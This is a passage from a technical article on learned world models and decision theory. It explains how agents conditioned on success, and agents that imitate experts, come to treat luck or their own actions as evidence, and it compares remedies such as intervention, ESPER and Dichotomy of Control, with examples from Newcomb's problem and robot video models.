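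Their example of a hidden bit, which an agent can reset or leave alone, shows how much the models can differ in size. Readings of the bit are right 90 per cent of the time. After a reset, one reading of 1 makes the probability that the bit is 1 equal to 0.9. A second raises it to 0.988 and a third to 0.9986. Each probability implies a slightly different forecast of the next reading, so the environment model needs infinitely many states. The joint model needs only five because the controller soon resets the bit, and a model of the controller alone needs a few, one for each stage of its routine.

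The model with the failure symbol is a restricted environment model, which covers only the actions that this agent might take. Baltieri and colleagues prove that the joint model determines the restricted one, which never needs more states than the joint model plus one for failure. In the example it needs six. Likewise, if a network trained on an agent's own behaviour has a compact hidden state, that state may describe the agent and its environment as they usually interact, and it needn't support the predictions a planner may need about actions that the agent never takes.

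When the agent can see into the box, the joint model can represent the correlation between the contents and the agent's later act, but an environment model can't, however much data the agent collects, because environment models assign no probabilities to acts.

### What a capable agent must know

Some agents have no explicit world model, only a policy. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if such an agent is good enough at a wide range of goals, anyone who can give it goals and watch its actions can extract a model of its environment. To find the probability P that action a in state s leads to state s′, we offer the agent a choice of two goals, set up so that its first action shows which one it has chosen. Both involve trying a in s 100 times. One goal is to reach s′ at most k times, and the other is to reach it more than k times. A capable agent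 picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. If P is 0.3, its choice will switch when k is about 30, so we can estimate P by varying k and finding where the choice switches.

If the agent can handle goals with up to n steps, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible, the error in the estimate of P is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.3, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.07. Agents that are competent over longer horizons must therefore contain more accurate models. But Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about P can be extracted from agents that care only about the next step, even if they act perfectly. The agents in the repeated Newcomb problems are close to this case, since they only need to know which act pays more in a single round.

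The theorem relies on a strict separation between agent and environment. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent observes the full state, that the probabilities never change, and that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. There is then a single number P to find, whatever the agent's policy. A predictor that foresees acts with fixed accuracy fits these assumptions if the payoff is treated as part of the next state. In the extracted model, taking one box would have a 99 per cent chance of leading to the million, but the model would not show whether the act caused the money to be there.

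When a predictor reads the agent's policy, the probability we are trying to measure has no fixed value. In Bell and colleagues' version, the chance of finding 10 after taking one box is p, the agent's own probability of taking one box. An agent asked to find a full box in more than k of its attempts could adopt a policy of always taking one box, which would raise that chance to 1.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to agents that see only part of the state. But the environment's probabilities still don't depend on the policy. Both theorems therefore concern models of the environment, and don't imply that a capable agent must also model itself or have a joint model that includes its own choices.

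## Learned models of whole trajectories and false beliefs about control

Some learned models generate a complete sequence of states and actions together instead of one moment at a time, and others are given the desired result before they produce the first action. Later steps can then influence earlier ones, which is useful for planning. But a model conditioned on a good result is also conditioned on the luck needed for it, so an agent using the model may act as if it could control chance events.

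### Plans that take shape all at once

A diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators, generates data by removing noise. In training, researchers add random noise to examples in small steps until nothing recognisable remains, and a network learns to undo each step. To generate something new, the network starts from pure noise and removes it over many passes. *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) applies this method to trajectories, which are histories of states and actions. Its system, Diffuser, treats a trajectory as a grid with one column for each time step and removes noise from all the columns together.

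In each pass, the network adjusts a column using only the nearby columns, both earlier and later. Over many passes, these local adjustments make the whole plan consistent. The passes don't correspond to moments in the plan. Janner and colleagues gave up generating the plan in time order because a planner may need P(s₁ | s₀, s_T), the probability of the next state given both the present state and a desired final one. They call prediction causal but say decision-making can be "anti-causal", since a decision now may depend on what is supposed to happen later.

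Diffuser is a learned constraint model. Training gives it a probability p(τ) for each trajectory τ, and the user multiplies this by a further weight h(τ):

new weight of τ = p(τ) × h(τ).

If the task is to reach a goal, h is zero for every trajectory that doesn't start at the present state and end at the goal. The program enforces this by overwriting those two states after every pass, and the network fills in the rest. This is the problem of the particle with both ends of its path fixed, except that the network has learned the law from data. If the task is to collect reward, h rises with the total reward, and the program nudges the states and actions to increase a learned estimate of that reward. The agent then carries out the first action and plans again.

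Since Diffuser doesn't chain one-step predictions, errors don't build up along the plan as they do in the step-by-step models of the last section. It can also join familiar pieces in new ways, and produced V-shaped paths after training only on straight ones. According to *Deep Generative Models for Decision-Making and Control* (2023), transformers (the networks behind most language models) that work step by step are better than Diffuser at abrupt details, such as the angle of a joint near a point of contact, but worse at searching for plans.

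A model can also run in time order and still let the end of the history influence the beginning. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a transformer on recorded behaviour to predict each action from the past and from the return, meaning the total reward still to come. Given a high return, the model produces actions that went with such returns in the records. Like the bit that the predictor announced before the hundred coin tosses, the return makes every later prediction conditional on a fact about the whole sequence. Researchers still develop models of this kind, such as *DT-JEPA* (2026).

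### How a filter for success changes the odds

*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) sets out the theory behind these methods, planning as inference. Each time step gets a yes-or-no variable for success, and the probability of success is exp(r), where r is the reward at that step. (Rewards must then be zero or negative, but subtracting the highest reward from all of them ensures this without changing the results.) Conditioning on success at every step multiplies the probability of each trajectory by the exponential of its total reward. Planning then means inferring which actions are probable given success at every step.

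The calculation runs backwards from the last step. For each state and action, it finds the probability of success from there on. The logarithm of this probability is the action's value Q, and V is the corresponding value of a state. If nothing happens by chance, Q is the reward plus the V of the next state, as in ordinary planning. If there is chance, the formula is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) exp V(s′).

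An ordinary planner would use the average of V(s′) here. The exponential instead gives the best outcomes far more weight than their probabilities warrant.

Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 2 or a gamble that pays 5 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, but the inference rule assigns it a value of log(0.1e⁵ + 0.9), about 2.76, and so ranks it above the sure reward. Filtering 2,000 runs, half with each option, shows why. After we subtract 5 from every reward, a win always counts as a success, a loss counts as one with probability e⁻⁵, and the sure reward with probability e⁻³.

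| Outcome | Runs | Chance of counting as a success | Runs left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gamble wins | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Gamble loses | 900 | 0.0067 | 6 |
| Sure reward | 1,000 | 0.050 | 50 |

Of the 106 gambles that remain, 100 are wins, so the filtered model assigns a probability of about 94 per cent to winning a gamble. Gambles make up 68 per cent of the remaining runs. An agent that gambled at that rate would average 0.98, when it could have had 2 every time.

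Levine interprets the error as a belief in partial control. The agent plans as if it could change the odds, at a cost that grows with the distance from the true ones. If raising the chance of a win from 0.1 to q costs

q log(q / 0.1) + (1 − q) log((1 − q) / 0.9),

then 5q minus this cost is highest at q = 0.94, where it equals 2.76.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) conditions on the agent's own act, not on success. Choosing the gamble is no evidence that it will win, so P(win | gamble) is still 0.1. EDT and causal decision theory both value the gamble at 0.5 and take the sure reward.

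In Newcomb's problem, conditioning on a high return can reverse EDT's advice. The highest return in the thousand simulated runs was $1,001,000, and all five agents who got it had taken both boxes. A return-conditioned model asked for that amount will therefore take both boxes. If the predictor is as accurate with the model as it was with the simulated agents, the model will average $11,000. If asked for $1,000,000 instead, it will take one box and average $990,000.

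Levine fixes this by holding the starting state and the dynamics at their true probabilities, so that inference changes only the policy. The formula then uses the average of V(s′) again, and the gamble's value falls to 0.5. The agent still gambles 18 per cent of the time, because the method favours varied behaviour as well as reward. Multiplying all the rewards by ten makes variety matter much less, and the corrected agent almost always takes the sure reward. Under the uncorrected rule, the same change makes the problem worse, because the gamble is then valued at 47.7 and the sure reward at only 20.

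### Agents that imitate lucky players

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, tested return-conditioned agents in games of chance. In their simplest game, a safe action always pays 1, while one of two gambles pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5. The records contain all three actions equally often. Of the records with a return of 1, two-thirds show the safe action and one-third show that gamble. An agent that imitates these records when asked for a return of 1 averages 2/3 − 2.5/3, or about −0.17. More data can't help, because the model already matches the proportions in the records.

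The other two tasks were versions of Connect Four and the sliding-tile puzzle 2048. In Connect Four, the opponent failed to play in the rightmost column 20 per cent of the time, and some of the records came from a player who always played there and so sometimes won by luck. In 2048, the agent got a reward of 1 for making a tile worth 128. The table gives each method's best average, out of a maximum of 1. Conservative Q-learning is a standard method that estimates expected rewards.

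| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four figure for the Decision Transformer is uncertain, because the paper's text gives its limit as 0.2. In the game 2048, the Decision Transformer did no better with all five million steps of data than with 5 per cent of them. Paster and colleagues point out that the usual benchmarks, such as Atari games and simulated robots, hide the problem because they involve almost no chance.

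Their remedy, ESPER, sorts the recorded trajectories into clusters and trains a second network to predict the environment's next response from the cluster labels. Training penalises labels that improve these predictions, so the clusters reflect what the players did rather than how lucky they were. The agent then conditions on the average return of a cluster instead of the return of a single run. A theorem explains why this works. An agent trained on records can reliably achieve a goal if and only if conditioning on that goal leaves the probabilities of the environment's responses unchanged. The goal of winning 5 from the gamble fails this test, because conditioning on it raises the chance of a win from 0.1 to 1.

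Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, turn the same idea into a constraint on what the agent may condition on. In their example, one action leads to a reward of 100 with probability 0.01 and another always pays 10. An agent asked for 100 picks the first and averages 1. Their agent conditions on z, a learned summary of the future, which must satisfy

I(rₜ; z | record so far, aₜ) = 0 and I(sₜ₊₁; z | record so far, aₜ) = 0,

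where I is mutual information. The summary may therefore reveal what the agent will do, but nothing more about rewards or states than the record and the action already reveal. Yang and colleagues prove that the average return the agent expects from a given z is then the average it gets, provided that training is perfect and the environment responds with the same probabilities as in the records.

Yang and colleagues' bandit experiment isolates a related fault. One arm of a slot machine pays 90 per cent of the time and the other pays 10 per cent, but the recorded player pulled the better arm in only 10 per cent of rounds. Both arms therefore account for the same number of wins, and an agent trained on these records and asked for a win pulls each arm half the time. Yang and colleagues' agent learned to pull the better arm. On a slippery frozen lake, where the agent often slides sideways, their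 method did no better than a Decision Transformer when the records came from nearly expert play, but it did better when half or more of the recorded moves were random.

### Acts that a model mistakes for evidence

A model can also mislead an agent without any request for success. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert's choices and results, but not on what the expert knew, learns that the expert picks each box half the time and always gets the prize. If an agent picks a box by sampling from this model, the model predicts a prize with certainty, whichever box was picked, although the real chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion, because the model treats its own action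 as evidence about where the prize is.

They also simulated a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60 per cent of the time, and each of the others 10 per cent. If an agent imitates the expert and treats its own pulls as the expert's, each pull multiplies the odds that the arm is best by 6 (0.6/0.1). A loss should then cut the odds to a third (0.25/0.75), but the two updates together still double them, so the agent becomes more confident in an arm after losing on it. In two of three runs of twenty rounds, the agent settled on a wrong arm.

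The solution is to treat the agent's own acts as interventions, using the do-operator. If θ is the location of the prize, then P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ), so the agent learns only from the results of its acts. In the slot-machine example, a loss then lowers the odds, as it should. In all three runs, the agent ended up mostly pulling the best arm.

The records don't supply the causal graph that this requires, so one solution is to keep the expert available during training. The agent acts, the expert reveals what they would have done in its place, and training makes the agent more likely to choose the expert's act next time. Fixed recordings don't allow this, because they don't show what happens after the agent departs from the recorded act. Ortega and colleagues note that ordinary reinforcement learning already handles acts correctly, since it treats them as outside inputs. This is true only if the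 model's probabilities are right for acts chosen without the expert's knowledge. A model that takes actions as inputs but learns only from the expert's records will also predict a prize for either box.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a related error, in which a model underestimates how well the agent will play later. In the paper's card game, a player chooses diamonds or hearts three times. Choosing diamonds all three times always wins, starting with hearts wins half the time, and anything else loses. Among players who choose at random, a quarter of those who start with diamonds win, compared with half of those who start with hearts. A model trained on these players and asked for a win therefore starts with diamonds only a third of the time, as if a random player would choose the other two cards. But once the model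 has started with diamonds, it always chooses diamonds twice more and wins, so diamonds is its best start.

Retraining the model on its own play shrinks both errors. In the card game, repeatedly retraining on the winning games raises the share that start with diamonds from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that this process converges to an optimal policy in finite problems where the agent observes the state and either wins or loses at the end.

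They also tested retraining in two experiments. In the first, a model that had learned noughts and crosses from all 255,168 possible games played a random opponent. When it was asked to win and moved first, it scored 0.71, and two rounds of retraining raised this to 0.83. In the second, a model learned to open padlocks from experts who knew each code, part of which changed from game to game. Retraining on its own attempts cut a measure of self-delusion from 1.39 to 0.18, as the model stopped predicting that the lock would open. Its success rate rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent because it still lacked the code.

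Retraining doesn't help with the gamble with a reward of 5, because the problem there is the definition of success. By that definition, the gamble succeeds in 106 runs and the sure reward in only 50, so every round of retraining makes gambling more common.

### Video and robot models in 2025 and 2026

Standard video generators produce all the frames of a fixed-length clip together, as *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) explains. Some robot models do the same. *DriftWorld* (2026) generates every future frame in a single pass from the past frames and a proposed sequence of actions, and the models in *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) produce 32 frames from 32 actions. According to *ABot-World-0* (2026), generating the whole clip together keeps the frames consistent and suits tasks with conditions at several points in time, such as filling in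 the middle of a video. But this makes it hard to show any frame before the rest are ready.

Interactive models have to generate video in order, because a user decides what to do next after seeing the latest frames. As *Mix Forcing* (2026) points out, the model has to produce each stretch of video without later frames or instructions. Google's Genie 3 and World Labs' RTFM both generate frames in real time from a user's input, according to World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026). Developers often start with a model that generates the whole video at once and convert it. *Advancing Open-source World Models* (2026) keeps two-way connections between frames within a short chunk but lets each chunk draw only on earlier ones. A converted model may not imitate the original well, because the original's videos depend on future information that the new model doesn't have.

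*Biwm* (2026) takes a middle course. It generates chunks in order but lets later frames revise earlier ones, which reduces the build-up of errors. Its forward order is therefore only the order in which it generates chunks, and the past it has generated can still change.

Robot models that predict video and actions jointly also come in both formats. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) generates video in order because this is faster and keeps the original frame rate, so that frames and actions stay aligned. *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* (2026) also generates in order, partly to take in real observations as they arrive. *Phoenix* (2026) denoises future frames and actions together, but information passes only from the frames to the actions, so the robot predicts what will happen and infers its own actions from that prediction. *GreenWAM* (2026) trains one network to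 predict video from a robot's movements, movements from video, or both together. *iWAM* (2026) avoids generating future video, which takes a lot of computation, by choosing actions from the internal signals of a video model.

When a model receives a whole sequence of actions and generates all the frames together, a later action can affect an earlier frame. Suppose that in recorded drives, people who braked at the tenth second had usually seen a pedestrian at the eighth. Given a braking action at the tenth second, the model might then generate a pedestrian at the eighth. This inference is sound for the recorded drivers, but not for a planner that is trying out the brakes at random.

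Several models are designed to keep later actions from affecting earlier frames. *Vid2World* (2025) ties each frame to the action just before it, and *CLAW* (2026) and *Infinite Worlds with Versatile Interactions* (2026) use masks that hide later actions or prompts from earlier frames. *Hy-Nomas* (2026) reports a leak. Its frames could draw on any action in their segment's caption, including actions from a different time, and later segments sometimes replayed earlier actions. The remedy was a finer mask. These papers mostly describe how to prevent leaks rather than measure their size. One could measure a leak by changing only the last action and checking whether the first frame changes. *What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (2026) runs a similar test in the opposite direction, corrupting or reordering the imagined frames to see how much the robot's actions change.

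A model that generates video frames in order can still encode information about later frames. *Video-Mirai* (2026) trains such a model to have foresight, and a small decoder can then reconstruct a rough future frame from the model's internal state. The reconstruction resembles the average of four different continuations from the same point, which suggests that the model represents a summary of possible futures rather than a single fixed one.

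Robot models are also optimistic about chance because they train on a selected set of videos, mostly of successes. In a test from *MiraBench* (2026), the instruction specified that the robot would fail to lift a milk carton, but the video model Wan2.2 showed it lifting the carton cleanly. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) measures how often a model predicts good results from actions that fail. It corrects this bias by disturbing successful actions, running the altered actions to see what happens, and training on both the successes and the failures. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) similarly argues that only newly executed actions can fill gaps in the data, since a model's own videos add no evidence.

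*StressDream* (2026) points out that all the randomness in a diffusion model comes from the initial noise, so whoever selects the noise selects the outcome. It uses this to test robot policies. A planner that searched for the best noise as well as the best actions would be treating luck as something it can choose, which is the same mistake made by the agent that prefers the gamble.

### What the cures take away

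Depending on the method used to correct the false belief, an agent that stops believing it controls luck might also stop accounting for real correlations, such as the one between its choice and a predictor's prediction. The next table compares the prize-or-frog problem with Newcomb's problem, using the same numbers as before and assuming that the predictor predicts this agent as accurately as it predicts everyone else.

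| How the agent supposes its act | Chance of a prize in the box it picks | Chance that the opaque box is full if it takes one box |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conditioning, with other people's records | 100% | 99% |
| Intervening | 50% | 50% |
| Conditioning, with its own records | 50% | 99% |
| What actually happens | 50% | 99% |

Intervening removes both correlations, as a defender of CDT would want, but an agent that wants to forecast its winnings needs the third row. The expert's choices carried information about the prize because the expert knew where it was. The agent's choices don't carry that information, but the predictor is accurate about the agent too. Retraining on the agent's own play therefore removes the correlation between choice and prize location while keeping the one between choice and prediction.

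The constraint in *Dichotomy of Control* also preserves the link with this predictor. It allows the summary z to encode that the agent will take one box, and people who do so average $990,000 in the records. It does not allow z to encode that the agent will take both boxes and happen to find the million. Levine's fix preserves the link if the model draws the payoff only after the act, but breaks it if the model's starting state includes the contents of the box, because the fix holds that state at its true probabilities.

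All of these methods have trouble when the predictor reads the policy, as in Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem. Taking both boxes pays more under any one policy, so if higher payoffs are more likely to count as successes, retraining on successes will lead the agent to take both boxes every time. It will then get half as much as an agent that always takes one box. If the records come from several policies, a summary that showed which policy was running would also give information about the payoff beyond what the act gives, so Yang and colleagues' constraint rules it out. Their guarantee doesn't apply here, because the environment responds differently to a new policy than it did to the policies in the records.

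Twins, meaning two copies of the same program, are a similar case. If they share their random numbers, they always act alike, and this is visible in their records. If each draws its own, their recorded actions under any one policy are uncorrelated. The constraint then treats the twin's behaviour as luck, even though a change to the program would change the behaviour of both.
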